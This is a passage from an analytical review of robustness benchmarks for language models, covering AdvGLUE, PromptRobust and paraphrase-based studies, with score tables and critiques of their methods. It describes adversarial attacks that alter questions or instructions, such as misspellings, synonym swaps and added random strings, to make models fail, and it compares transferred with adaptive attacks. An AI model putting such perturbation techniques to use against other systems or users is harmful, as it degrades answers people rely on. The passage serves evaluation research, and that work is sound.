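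Because every model gets the same test, scores from different years can be compared. *Robustness Over Time* (2023) uses AdvGLUE to compare successive versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. However, models newer than the collection face only transferred attacks, meaning inputs designed to fool earlier models.

### Building AdvGLUE

GLUE is a set of language tests from 2018 on which researchers compared models such as BERT. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) provides a harder version of five of its tasks. Two are SST-2, which uses film reviews, and MNLI, an inference test. In the other three, a model must decide whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing (QQP), whether one text follows from another (RTE), or whether a text answers a question (QNLI).

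The researchers used 14 sources of adversarial examples. Many are the word-replacement attacks described earlier, but others misspell words, restructure sentences or add distracting text such as a random web address. Four consist of examples that people wrote, or generated from templates, to catch models out. The hidden test set has 4,978 items:

| Kind of item | Number | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
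| Words replaced (TextFooler, BERT-Attack, SememePSO) | 1,251 | 25 |
| Words misspelled (TextBugger) | 933 | 19 |
| Several word-level changes combined | 362 | 7 |
| Sentence restructured | 672 | 13 |
| Distracting text added | 1,013 | 20 |
| Written by people or from templates | 747 | 15 |

Only about 39% of the items are clearly rewordings, so a model's overall AdvGLUE score mostly measures other things.

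Wang and colleagues ran the automatic attacks against BERT, its 2019 successor RoBERTa, and a group of RoBERTa models voting together. They kept an example only if it fooled all three. They then dropped any word-level example that changed more than 15% of the words, and five crowdworkers labelled each remaining example. The researchers kept an example if at least four of the five workers chose its original label.

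This process discarded about 90% of the automatic examples. The paper's breakdown doesn't support its abstract's claim that these examples changed the meaning or misled the annotators. The table shows what happened to the word-level examples, as percentages of all those the attacks produced.

| Task | Did not fool all three models | Changed too many words | Workers disagreed | Workers chose another label | Kept |
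|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 61.5 | 16.0 | 8.1 | 3.9 | 10.4 |
| QQP | 50.7 | 34.0 | 5.7 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| MNLI | 41.4 | 39.4 | 8.6 | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| RTE | 56.0 | 21.4 | 7.1 | 5.9 | 9.5 |
| QNLI | 63.6 | 18.6 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 5.4 |

Most examples were removed because they failed to fool a second or third model, which does not measure their quality. Workers rejected 53% to 71% of the examples they saw. That is a better estimate of how many were faulty, but still a high one, because the same workers labelled only 80% to 89% of ordinary GLUE questions correctly.

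The filter also let some odd wordings through. In one QQP item, "influenced your life" became "infected your life", and the workers still agreed that the two questions meant the same thing.

### Scores from BERT to GPT-4

The 2021 results are outdated. The last two rows of the table come from *DecodingTrust* (2023), a broad assessment of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. All figures are average accuracy in percent.

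| Model | Year of test | Ordinary GLUE questions | AdvGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (large) | 2021 | 85.8 | 33.7 |
| ELECTRA (large) | 2021 | 93.2 | 41.7 |
| RoBERTa (large) | 2021 | 91.4 | 50.2 |
| DeBERTa (large) | 2021 | 92.7 | 60.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2023 | 79.1 | 67.4 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 87.6 | 78.2 |

GPT-4 lost about nine points, while the four older models lost 32 to 52. GPT-4 was less accurate than most of them on the ordinary questions, because they had been trained on GLUE examples and GPT-4 was given only an instruction.

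On QQP, GPT-3.5 scored 85.4% on the ordinary questions and 82.0% on the adversarial ones when given a short instruction. With a more detailed instruction, it scored 61.1% and 56.2%. The more detailed instruction therefore lowered its score by about 25 points, while the adversarial questions lowered it by three to five.

Zhu and colleagues report a score of 66.9% for GPT-4, 11 points below the one in *DecodingTrust*. Their percentages are consistent with testing on AdvGLUE's public development set, which has only 738 items. *On the Robustness of ChatGPT* (2023) also uses that set because the test set is hidden. The development set has just 78 QQP pairs, so a score of 75% on them has a margin of error of about ten points either way. The two GPT-4 tests also used different instructions. With two published results, a quoted AdvGLUE score for GPT-4 is ambiguous unless its source is named.

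Published AdvGLUE scores for models from 2025 and 2026 are hard to find, but researchers still use an offshoot, AdvGLUE++. For example, *Decomposed Trust* (2025) applies it to language models compressed to save memory.

### PromptRobust: attacking the instruction

AdvGLUE alters the questions, while PromptRobust, which Zhu and colleagues first circulated as PromptBench, alters only the instruction that comes before them. A developer typically writes one instruction and uses it for thousands of inputs, so one bad wording can make all the answers worse. PromptRobust searches for the version of the instruction that does the most damage across a whole set of questions.

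Zhu and colleagues adapted seven attacks and sorted them into four levels. The examples below are altered versions of the instruction "As a mathematics instructor, calculate the answer to the following problem". The last column gives the average performance drop across the models and datasets.

| Level | Attack | Example of the change | Average drop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character | TextBugger | "instructor" becomes "instructorr" | 21 |
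| Character | DeepWordBug | "answer" becomes "answex" | 17 |
| Word | TextFooler | "answer" becomes "address" | 31 |
| Word | BERT-Attack | "answer" becomes "sum" | 33 |
| Sentence | CheckList | Adds a random string such as "KjPJJ2a7RB" | 12 |
| Sentence | StressTest | Adds "and false is not true" | 11 |
| Meaning | Back-translation | The whole instruction becomes "Compute the result of" | 22 |

For the meaning level, the researchers wrote instructions in Chinese, French, Arabic, Spanish, Japanese and Korean and translated them into English, to imitate how speakers of those languages might phrase a request. This is the only level that paraphrases whole instructions.

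PromptRobust tests models on 13 datasets covering eight tasks, including sentiment analysis, translation, reading comprehension and mathematics. The researchers started with nine models and dropped three that did badly even with ordinary instructions. They attacked five of the other six directly, using three instructions of each of four types. This would have produced 5,460 altered instructions, but two of the models couldn't handle four of the datasets, so the total was 4,788.

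The *performance drop rate* compares a model's total score with the altered instruction to its score with the original:

$$PDR = 1 - \frac{\sum_{(x,y)} M[f(A(P), x), y]}{\sum_{(x,y)} M[f(P, x), y]}.$$

Here $P$ is the instruction, $A(P)$ is the altered version, $x$ is a question, $y$ is its right answer and $f$ is the model. $M$ is the score for one reply, which is 1 or 0 in a classification task. A fall from 80% to 60% accuracy is a drop rate of 25%, and a negative rate means the model did better with the altered instruction.

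Word-level attacks reduced performance the most. PromptRobust reports a 33% drop for the stronger of them in its results but 39% in its introduction, and doesn't explain the difference. These attacks are also the most likely to change what the instruction asks for. If the altered prompt tells a model to calculate "the address" of a problem, a wrong answer is partly the prompt's fault.

Five people compared 100 altered instructions with the originals and accepted about 85% of them. The sample excluded sentence-level attacks, which leave the original text intact. The judges' standard seems generous, since they accepted "Resolve the following mathematical answer along with" as a version of "Resolve the following mathematical question associated with". When Zhu and colleagues removed the rejected instructions, the average performance drop went from 33% to 31% for BERT-Attack and from 31% to 29%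 for TextFooler. The rejected instructions therefore explain little of the drop, but altered instructions that the judges accepted too leniently could still explain some of it.

Including three worked examples in the instructions also helped the models. Their performance fell by 21% on average with the examples and by 33% to 34% without them, probably because a model can infer the task from the examples when the instruction is garbled.

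### What the averages hide

GPT-4's average drop in these tests was 8%, but results ranged from a 2% improvement with CheckList to a 27% drop with BERT-Attack. The 27% figure is more relevant for security because an attacker would choose BERT-Attack. The drop would be at least as large if the attacker chose the best attack for each dataset.

Scores were lowest when Zhu and colleagues combined the two collections. GPT-4 scored 66.9% on AdvGLUE's questions with ordinary instructions and 10.7% with instructions that TextFooler had altered. On three of the five tasks its accuracy was 2% or less, which is far worse than guessing on two-way questions. Many of these failures are probably replies that matched none of the allowed labels. Elsewhere in the study, a model replied to one altered instruction with "None of the above choices", which counts as wrong.

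A relative measure can also exaggerate the effect of an attack. Vicuna had the largest average drop, at 69%, but its accuracy on SST-2 averaged only 21% even with ordinary instructions. When Zhu and colleagues gave Vicuna the BERT-Attack instructions they had built against Flan-T5, a small Google model, its score on average more than doubled, a sign of how erratic the measure becomes when the starting score is low. Wang and Lin warn that attack success rate has the same problem, because a low rate is misleading if the model was inaccurate before the attack.

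### Transferred against adaptive attacks

PromptRobust gave GPT-4 an easier test than the other models. Attacking GPT-4 directly would have cost too much, so Zhu and colleagues tested it with the instructions they had built against ChatGPT. Their results on other models show how much difference reusing instructions in this way can make. The table gives average drop rates in percent for BERT-Attack.

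| Model tested | Attacked directly | Wordings built against ChatGPT | Against Flan-T5 | Against UL2 | Against Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 34 | – | 18 | 15 | 6 |
| Flan-T5 (large) | 21 | 5 | – | 5 | 5 |
| UL2 | 16 | 8 | 11 | – | 3 |

The transferred wordings did between about a sixth and two-thirds as much damage as the adaptive attack, even though the researchers had picked the most damaging ones from each source model. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 may appear robust because the attacks transferred poorly. A direct attack on it would probably have done more damage.

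AdvGLUE kept a TextFooler item only if all three models used to build the benchmark got it wrong. Wang and colleagues then retrained BERT and RoBERTa from different random starting points. The new BERT answered 42% of those items correctly and the new RoBERTa 57%. Neither model had been made more robust, so the items were partly fitted to the quirks of the original copies.

Wang and colleagues discuss the objection that a model could top their ranking just by making different mistakes from the models they attacked. They reply that ELECTRA, which was not one of those models, scored lower than RoBERTa. This shows that the attacks transfer to some extent between models from 2019 and 2020, but not whether they transfer to models built years later in other ways.

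*DecodingTrust* tests this by rebuilding the word-level part of the collection as AdvGLUE++, using five word-level attacks on three open chat models from 2023. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Model tested | AdvGLUE | Rebuilt against Alpaca | Rebuilt against Vicuna | Rebuilt against StableVicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 78.2 | 55.6 | 59.0 | 63.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 67.4 | 49.2 | 50.4 | 59.7 |

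AdvGLUE includes attacks of every kind, so it is fairer to compare only the word-level items. GPT-4 got 20% of them wrong in AdvGLUE and 41% wrong in the version rebuilt against Alpaca. The rebuilt attacks were still transferred from other models, but from ones more closely related to GPT-4. Alpaca learned to follow instructions from examples that GPT-3.5 had written, and Vicuna from conversations that users had shared.

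Some of the extra failures may come from faulty questions. GPT-4's accuracy on QQP fell from 92% to 23%, well below the 50% that guessing would give. GPT-4 may make the same mistakes as Alpaca, but changing one word in a pair of matching questions can also stop them from matching, making "no" the right answer. Unless people screened the rebuilt pairs as strictly as the AdvGLUE workers did, the true gap is smaller than the one in the table.

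Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, ran new attacks on instructions against Llama 3 8B, from 2024, and Flan-T5. Using TextFooler and DeepWordBug on three GLUE tasks, they measured average performance drops of 19% for Llama 3 and 6% for Flan-T5. In PromptRobust, Flan-T5 lost about 18% on the same three tasks, but that average covers all seven attacks. Each team also set its own search limits and word rules, so results are not necessarily comparable even when the attacks are run afresh. Agrawal and colleagues found that performance tended to drop more the further an altered instruction was from the original in meaning, which again suggests that some of the drop comes from instructions that no longer describe the same task.

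Attacks may transfer better within a family of models. *AdversaBench* (Khandelwal, 2026) reports that attacks found on Llama 3.1 8B also worked on the larger Llama 3.3 70B, but the test used only 15 prompts.

### Ageing and leakage

PromptRobust's instructions and AdvGLUE's development set are public, so they can leak into training data. AdvGLUE's test set is hidden, but this helps only partly because most of its items are slightly altered GLUE development questions, which have long been online with their answers. Zhu and colleagues suggest that memorisation may explain part of the robustness they measured.

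Agrawal and colleagues openly trained a model on such items, using 2,900 pairs of altered and original texts from AdvGLUE and PromptBench to teach it to undo the alterations. This cut the average drop by 59%, compared with 44% for an untrained model repeatedly asked to make the same repairs. Training on these pairs is a reasonable way to build a defence, but the six test instructions also came from PromptBench, so some of the trained model's advantage may come from familiarity with that collection's style. After such training, a good score on either collection would no longer show how the model copes with unfamiliar alterations.

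Newer evidence suggests that memory may matter less than this implies. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested eight large language models on GLUE and on ANLI, a set of inference questions that people wrote to fool models. They damaged the text heavily, for example by removing every noun or shuffling the words. They found no link between how well each model held up and signs that it had seen the questions in training. For two of the models, they could count exact matches in the public training data. Their strongest evidence comes from 368 new questions that none of the models can have seen.

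Their explanation is less reassuring for AdvGLUE, which draws on both sources. They argue that models hold up because the datasets contain shortcuts, cues that give away the answer without any understanding of the text. For instance, a "not" in the second sentence may often go with the label "contradiction". Rewording leaves many such cues in place, so a model can answer a reworded question correctly without understanding it. The only model that departed from this pattern was one that reasons before answering.

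Attack methods also become outdated. Wang and Lin point out that the two standard libraries, TextAttack and OpenAttack, contain only methods from before 2021. A team that uses these libraries to rerun attacks against a 2026 model generates new wordings, but only with those older methods.

### When a good score is still informative

A low score on a fixed set is good evidence of weakness if the items are sound, even if the set is old, and the same is true of search attacks. A high score is only an upper limit on the model's accuracy against an attacker who could use the same wordings and search for more.

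That limit is worth knowing in some settings. Spammers often copy messages that have worked before, and a filter's score on a collection of such messages measures its protection against copying fairly directly. A fixed set also suits comparisons between versions of one product, because a fall in accuracy after an update can't come from a change in the questions. The test should be large enough that chance doesn't explain the fall, and it should use the same instruction each time.

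A good score is also more convincing when the tester reports accuracy on the original questions and results for each attack, and when the altered items are hidden or new. Such tests can still reveal weaknesses in recent models. In *Brittlebench*, which does not search for failures, GPT-5's average drop ranged from under 1% to about 9% depending on the kind of change, and Claude Opus 4.5's ranged from under 1% to about 6%.

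## Standard benchmarks with the questions reworded

AdvGLUE and PromptRobust consist mostly of wordings designed to make models fail. In a gentler test, researchers have a language model reword the questions in an ordinary benchmark, then compare other models' scores on the two versions. Because the rewordings aren't selected to cause failures, the results are more relevant to ordinary users than to attackers.

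Rewording the questions lowers models' scores by anywhere from under one point on average to nearly eight, depending on the study and the benchmark. Much of this variation seems to come from whether the researchers also reworded the answer options and how carefully they screened out faulty rewordings.

### Synonyms and sentence structure

In *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (February 2026), Kostić, Fallon and colleagues tested 23 models on three benchmarks. The newest models include GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, from August 2025. They made two new versions of each benchmark. For the first, Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, replaced words with synonyms. For the second, a grammar parser identified the subject, object and other parts of each sentence, and Llama rearranged them according to one of eight rules. One rule turns active sentences into passive ones, and another turns "gave him the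 book" into "gave the book to him".

The table shows the average losses. Kendall's tau compares the ranking of the 23 models before and after rewording, and equals 1 if every pair of models keeps its order.

| Benchmark | Task | Loss from synonyms | Loss from new structure | Tau, synonyms | Tau, new structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple choice | 7.72 points | 1.64 points | 0.98 | 0.99 |
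| SQuAD | Finding the answer in a passage | 3.38 points | 2.72 points | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| AMEGA | Open medical questions, marked out of 50 | 1.25 marks | 0.54 marks | 0.89 | 0.87 |

The SQuAD figures are F1 scores, which give partial credit for answers that share words with the right one. Kostić and colleagues conclude that models depend more on familiar words than on grammar. But the comparison is not quite even, because Llama rearranged a sentence only if one of the eight rules fitted it. The rearranged version therefore probably alters less of the text than the synonym version, which also changed something the rearranged version did not.

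### Reworded answer options

The paper's example question asks which of four approaches expresses the psychologist Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others. The correct option, "Hierarchy of needs", becomes "Ladder of necessities" in the synonym version. The wrong options change too, so "Expectancy-value", a theory of motivation, becomes "Anticipation-benefit". Llama replaced these technical terms despite instructions to preserve such terms. A psychology student who knows Maslow's theory by name would have to guess which option referred to it. Kostić and colleagues report no human check of the rewordings.

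The SQuAD results hint that the answer options matter. There, the instructions required Llama to leave the answer in the passage unchanged, and synonyms lowered the score by only 0.7 points more than new sentence structure did. On MMLU the difference was 6.1 points. SQuAD differs from MMLU in other ways too, so this is not a controlled test.

*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (Janeiro, Videau and colleagues, June 2026) examines answer options under a common way of scoring multiple-choice tests. The testing program calculates the probability the model assigns to the text of each option and takes the most probable one as its answer, so the model never names a letter. A correct option in unfamiliar words can then score lower than a wrong option in familiar ones. For example, the models tend to assign a higher probability to "Streak test" than to "Drag an edge of the mineral across a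 tile".

To separate the effect of wording from that of knowledge, Janeiro and colleagues trained English models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on a collection of documents, and Spanish models of the same sizes on a translation of it. They also trained an English model on text translated into Spanish and back. Replacing only the correct option with its most probable paraphrase raised the smallest English model's accuracy on an easy science test by about 8 points, while doing the same to only the wrong options lowered it by about 12. These are best and worst cases, because the researchers always took the most probable paraphrase. Chat models that read all four options and name a letter may also depend less on each option's wording. Even so, the experiment makes it plausible that changing a few words in the options could move a score by several points.

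A simple calculation indicates how many faulty questions it would take to explain the MMLU result. Suppose that a share $f$ of the reworded questions no longer has a recognisable right answer, and that a model guesses among the four options on those. If its original accuracy was $A$ percent, it loses

$$\text{loss} = f\,(A - 25)$$

points, even if it is perfectly robust to sound rewordings. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84.9% and lost 8.8 points, so an $f$ of about 15% would account for its whole loss. That is not an outlandish figure, since the hand checks described earlier found that between 4% and 38% of paraphrases had changed the meaning, depending on the model that wrote them. Some of the 7.72 points is surely real sensitivity to wording, but without a human check nobody can say how much.

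### Human checks and the size of the drop

Faghih and colleagues (July 2026) checked their rewordings much more carefully. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, then checked in a separate step whether each one asked for the same thing as the original. A second, smaller model then had to confirm that each version entailed the other. Finally, five annotators judged whether the two questions in each of about 1,250 pairs asked exactly the same thing.

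The annotators agreed with the automatic filter on 92% to 98% of the pairs, depending on the benchmark. The 13 models' average accuracy over all wordings was usually within five points of their accuracy on the original, and always within 7.3. The table shows both findings. The means are averages of each model's published results.

| Benchmark | Rewordings that annotators rejected (%) | Mean change in accuracy (points) | Range across 13 models (points) |
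|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (popular misconceptions) | 2.0 | −0.6 | −3.9 to +2.9 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 3.1 | −0.7 | −2.4 to +0.1 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 5.4 | −2.9 | −7.3 to +3.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 7.6 | −5.2 | −6.4 to −3.3 |

Accuracy fell further on benchmarks where annotators rejected more of the rewordings, and in every row the mean fall is smaller than the rejected share. Four benchmarks are too few to establish a pattern. Rewording may also do more harm in mathematics, where every number and condition matters. On SimpleQA, nine of the 13 models answered at most 5% of the questions correctly, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

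Faghih and colleagues repeated their GSM8K analysis with a stricter filter, keeping a paraphrase only if GPT-5 also judged it equivalent. Agreement with the annotators rose from 92.4% to about 97.7%. They scored 15 models by majority result, meaning the result each model gave most often across the wordings. Under the original filter, 12 models did worse by this measure than on the original wording. Under the stricter filter, only seven did, and all 15 improved, by 0.2 to 2.3 points. Removing doubtful paraphrases therefore removed most of the apparent loss, at least by this measure. Faulty paraphrases affect averages over wordings more, because a single bad wording lowers the average but seldom changes the majority result.

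*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (September 2025) used GPT-4o mini to write five paraphrases of each of almost 53,000 questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks, leaving the answer options unchanged. On MMLU, 28 of 34 models scored lower on a random mixture of wordings than on the original questions, five scored about the same and one scored higher. Averaged over all models and benchmarks, accuracy was about 59% on the original questions and 54% on the paraphrases, though the two averages may not cover exactly the same questions. All the models dated from 2024 or earlier.

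The researchers in this study infer the quality of their paraphrases from the models' answers. As they added paraphrases, the models gave more distinct answers per question. The researchers take this as a sign that the wordings varied while keeping their meaning. But adding a wording can never reduce the number of distinct answers, even if it changes the meaning of the question. The researchers leave manual checks to future work.

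### Rankings that hold, and where they slip

A benchmark that overstates every model's ability by the same amount can still rank models correctly. In the September 2025 study, the rankings before and after rewording had a tau above 0.9 on all six benchmarks. On MMLU, Kostić and colleagues found a tau of 0.98 even though the average score fell by nearly eight points. In their published scores for 23 models, only two pairs changed places. GPT-4.1-mini overtook GPT-OSS-20b, and Gemma 3 4B overtook Llama 3.2 3B. The models in each pair had been less than one point apart.

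The tau of 0.98 is partly due to the choice of models. Their original MMLU scores ranged from 13% to 86%, and no plausible rewording would lift the worst model above the best. People who consult a leaderboard usually want to choose between models a point or two apart, and rewording can change their order much more easily. Janeiro and colleagues cite *Brittlebench* as finding that small changes to prompts flipped rankings in most comparisons, which is consistent with a tau of 0.98 if the flips occurred between models with similar scores.

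On SQuAD and AMEGA, the models' scores are closer together and more models change rank. GPT-4.1-nano, for instance, fell from eighth to twelfth on SQuAD when words were replaced with synonyms. Kostić and colleagues present these changes as evidence that leaderboards for complex tasks are fragile. The changes may be partly noise, particularly on AMEGA, which has only 135 questions and uses a language model to mark the answers. Marking a second set of answers to the original questions would show how much the ranking changes without any rewording.

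### Answers that flip behind a steady average

Faghih and colleagues' main result is that a model's score can stay steady while many of its answers change, as the mismatch rate defined earlier shows. GPT-4o scored 79.2% on MATH-500 both on the original wordings and by majority, but its mismatch rate was 9.7%. Its answers went from right to wrong on about 5% of the questions and from wrong to right on an equal number.

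Small models had the highest mismatch rates in the paper, about 23%. GPT-4.1's rate was 3.1% on GSM8K, 4.9% on MATH-500, 9.1% on TruthfulQA and 13.9% on SimpleQA.

The mismatch rates for the two factual benchmarks are less alarming than they look, because the three-way grading described earlier also counts a switch from a wrong answer to no answer as a mismatch. Qwen-3 1.7B had a mismatch rate of 21.8% on SimpleQA, but it answered only 1.1% of the questions correctly in the original wording and 0.6% by majority. At most 1.7% of the questions can therefore have switched to or from a right answer, and nearly all the mismatches were between a wrong answer and none. That is also a kind of instability, but the paper's statement that up to 23% of questions change "correctness labels" could be read as meaning that many more answers changed between right and wrong.

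Two multiple-choice studies also found frequent changes. In the September 2025 study, the average model changed its answer across six wordings on 15% to 30% of questions, depending on the benchmark. For *RoParQ*, Choi (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each write one paraphrase of every question. Llama 3.1 8B then answered the original and both paraphrases with the options in eight different orders, and passed a wording only if it was right in all eight. Choi kept only the questions on which Llama passed one or two of the three wordings.

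Because of this selection, scores on RoParQ can't show how often models waver on ordinary questions. The selection process does give an indication for Llama, which wavered on 18% of the screened MMLU questions and 38% of those from MathQA, a set of mathematics problems. Over the whole general-knowledge part, it wavered on 24%, although its accuracy barely moved, from 78.5% on the original wording to 77.0% on Gemini's and 79.2% on Claude's. The 24% includes some questions on which the order of the options affected Llama, so it is an upper estimate of the effect of wording.

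Faulty paraphrases matter more for these measures than for averages. If a share $q$ of rewordings is faulty and each question has $k$ of them, the share of questions with at least one faulty rewording is

$$1 - (1 - q)^k,$$

provided that the faults fall at random. With 5% faulty and four rewordings per question, 18.5% of the sets contain a fault. Faghih and colleagues used an average of 8.4 paraphrases per question on GSM8K, and annotators rejected 7.6%, which gives 49%. Under the stricter filters the same sum gives 10% to 16%.

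Most of these doubtful paraphrases evidently do little harm, because GPT-4.1 gave conflicting results on only 15% of the GSM8K questions. But 15% is well below 49%, so faulty paraphrases could in principle account for all of GPT-4.1's conflicts. They also affect accuracy in all wordings, which drops as soon as one bad paraphrase draws a wrong answer. They affect the mismatch rate less, for the same reason that they affect majorities less. When Faghih and colleagues added GPT-5 to their filter, the mismatch rate fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini. It hardly changed for the weakest models (17.7% to 18.8% for Qwen-3 0.6B). So the small models' flips look real, while a third to a half of the stronger models' flips may have come from the paraphrases.

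### The worst of several wordings

Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, argue that evaluations should report a model's score on the worst wording, as a lower bound on its performance. Their benchmark, RobustAlpacaEval, covers open-ended requests of the kind that people send to chat models. GPT-4 wrote ten paraphrases of each request, and people checked every paraphrase and corrected it where necessary. GPT-4 Turbo compared each model's reply with its own reply to the same request and estimated the probability that the model's was better, so 50% means equal quality.

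| Model | Original wording (%) | Average of 11 wordings (%) | Worst (%) | Best (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 17.5 | 20.0 | 5.4 | 39.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 25.6 | 19.5 | 5.4 | 43.5 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 29.6 | 31.0 | 8.7 | 62.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 32.2 | 29.2 | 9.4 | 54.9 |

The best and worst wordings for Llama 2 70B were 45 points apart, but this gap tends to grow with the number of wordings tested. The standard deviation across wordings was 15.6 points. Among 11 draws from a bell curve, the highest and lowest are about 3.2 standard deviations apart on average, which would be nearly 50 points here. With five wordings, the expected gap would be about 36 points. The standard deviation is therefore more useful for comparing studies. Part of this variation probably comes from the scoring, since one model's verdict on a single pair of open-ended replies is not very precise.

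Cao and colleagues looked for wordings that were worst for every model and found almost none, which makes it hard for a developer to find the bad wordings once and warn users against them. Agreement between their seven models' rankings of the 11 wordings, measured by Kendall's W (where 1 is complete agreement), was 0.24. Seven unrelated rankings would average about 0.14, because W is never zero on average for a small group. The paper describes agreement within model families as moderate, but the two Gemma models scored 0.55 where unrelated rankings would average 0.50, and the three Llama models scored 0.44 where unrelated rankings would average 0.33. Even within a family, then, knowing that a wording is bad for one model does little to predict whether it is bad for another. This fits the weak transfer of altered instructions in PromptRobust.

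The newest model with worst-case results of this kind is GPT-5, from August 2025. *Hallucination-R1* trained a small model to write paraphrases that cause errors in Qwen2.5-3B, then tried the paraphrases on other models. GPT-5 failed 9.8% of the factual questions from SimpleQuestions that it had answered correctly in the original wording after one rewording, and 25.3% after at least one of five. On TruthfulQA the figures were 4.5% and 11.9%.

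If each rewording had an independent 9.8% chance of causing a failure, GPT-5 would have failed at least one of five rewordings on about 40% of the questions. The actual figure is lower, which suggests that the failures cluster on certain questions, perhaps about facts that GPT-5 recalls less reliably. Some of the failures may be due to faulty paraphrases, as noted earlier. The tests also used only questions that GPT-5 had first answered correctly, so they miss any cases where rewording would have corrected a wrong answer.

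### Model size

Kostić and colleagues report that larger models are less robust on MMLU. Among models whose size is public, the drop in accuracy from synonyms rises with the logarithm of the number of parameters, with a correlation of 0.84. The paper calls the idea that bigger models are more stable a fallacy.

The correlation depends heavily on the lowest-scoring models. Gemma 3 270M, the smallest model, got 13.3% of the questions right, and Llama 3.2 1B got 25.7%, where guessing yields 25%. Rewording the questions doesn't lower the accuracy of a model that is already guessing. Without the three models that scored below 40%, the correlation among the remaining 14 open models falls to 0.64.

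The comparison reverses if each model's loss in accuracy is divided by its margin over guessing, as in the last column of the table.

| Model | Original accuracy (%) | Loss from synonyms (points) | Loss as a share of the margin over 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 13.3 | −0.3 | no margin |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25.7 | 0.9 | margin too small |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 58.0 | 7.0 | 21% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 57.2 | 5.7 | 18% |
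| Qwen3 4B | 66.0 | 9.7 | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 | 8.1 | 21% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.4 | 9.3 | 17% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 86.1 | 9.7 | 16% |
| Qwen3 235B | 85.5 | 9.4 | 16% |

Across the 14 models, this share has a correlation of −0.79 with size, so on this measure the larger models are more robust. Dividing by the whole score instead gives −0.38, which is too weak to mean much with 14 models. Neither result supports the claim that larger models are more fragile on MMLU. Kostić and colleagues' own results on the other two benchmarks also show larger models losing less under synonyms, with correlations of −0.47 on SQuAD and −0.67 on AMEGA.

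Faghih and colleagues could test the effect of size more cleanly because they had six versions of Qwen 3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Larger versions were both more accurate and more consistent. Letting the models reason at length before answering improved both further, although many flips remained. The September 2025 study found little benefit from step-by-step reasoning. Taking a majority vote over five reasoning attempts usually added less than three points of accuracy, and consistency fell by about 7%. Unlike Qwen 3, most of the models in that study had not learned to reason at length in training, and some invented steps.

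Consistency should be read alongside accuracy, because a model can be consistently wrong. In the September 2025 study, six of the 34 models scored about 24% on every benchmark, as a program that always picks the same option number would. A model that always picks the same option never changes its answer, so it would look perfectly robust. This probably explains much of the paper's finding that, among models of up to 15 billion parameters, the less accurate ones were more consistent (a correlation of −0.51). Among larger models, the more accurate ones were more consistent (0.79).

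RoParQ has the same weakness. Its score is based on how much a model's accuracy on a question varies across the three wordings. Mistral 7B solved only 34% of the mathematics questions and Llama 3.1 8B solved 74%, but Mistral scored as more consistent. Llama was also at a disadvantage because Choi had chosen questions on which it was inconsistent.

### Rewording and memorised benchmarks

Accuracy may fall after rewording because the model memorised the original questions or, as noted earlier, because the rewordings are faulty. If the rewordings are sound, the answers of a model with no memory of the questions should change from wrong to right about as often as from right to wrong.

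Faghih and colleagues' results seem better explained by faulty rewordings than by memorisation. Models that had memorised GSM8K should do worse on sound paraphrases, but stricter filtering removed most of the loss measured by majority. TruthfulQA has also been public for years, and accuracy there fell by only 0.6 points on average. The researchers instead point out that models often fail on the original wording and succeed on a paraphrase, which memorising the original can't explain. This shows that memorisation isn't the only factor, but a model could still have memorised some questions and waver on the rest.

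The September 2025 study used the age of the benchmarks to look for signs of memorisation. On older benchmarks, more models did better on the original wording than on paraphrases, as memorisation would predict. However, the correlation across the six benchmarks was only −0.33, and with six points it would have to exceed about 0.8 in size to be statistically significant. All six benchmarks also date from 2017 to 2020, before any of the tested models, so every model's training data could have included all of them.

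A better test would apply the same rewording procedure to benchmark questions and to new questions of the same kind. If scores fell equally on both sets, the rewording itself would be the cause. A larger fall on the benchmark questions would be evidence of memorisation.

### Attempts to steady the answers

Choi trained three small models to restate a question, paraphrase it and check that the answer stayed the same before giving a final answer. On general knowledge, the spread in Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy across wordings fell by about a quarter. But its accuracy on mathematics fell from 73.8% to 68.5%, and Mistral 7B became slightly less consistent on mathematics. The trained models received a prompt that asked for the paraphrase step, while the untrained ones received a plain prompt, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of training from that of the prompt.

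Faghih and colleagues used only a prompt, asking seven models to paraphrase each question several times before answering it, on part of SimpleQA. Six of the seven gave more correct answers, which the paper presents as recovering hidden knowledge. For most of them, wrong answers increased far more. GPT-3.5 went from 9.2% to 12.3% correct and from 39.5% to 68.2% incorrect, and Qwen-3 8B went from 2.7% to 4.0% correct and from 48.3% to 76.3% incorrect. The prompt mainly made these models abstain less often. GPT-4.1 gained 2.4 percentage points in correct answers with almost no extra errors, while GPT-4o answered fewer questions correctly than it did without the prompt.

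Cao and colleagues found that most existing techniques did little to improve performance on the worst wording, though a voting method made results steadier. *Hallucination-R1* cites their work and a 2025 paper by Fu and Barez on latent adversarial robustness. Training for latent robustness disturbs a model's internal representation of a question, so the trainer doesn't have to find actual paraphrases that hurt performance.

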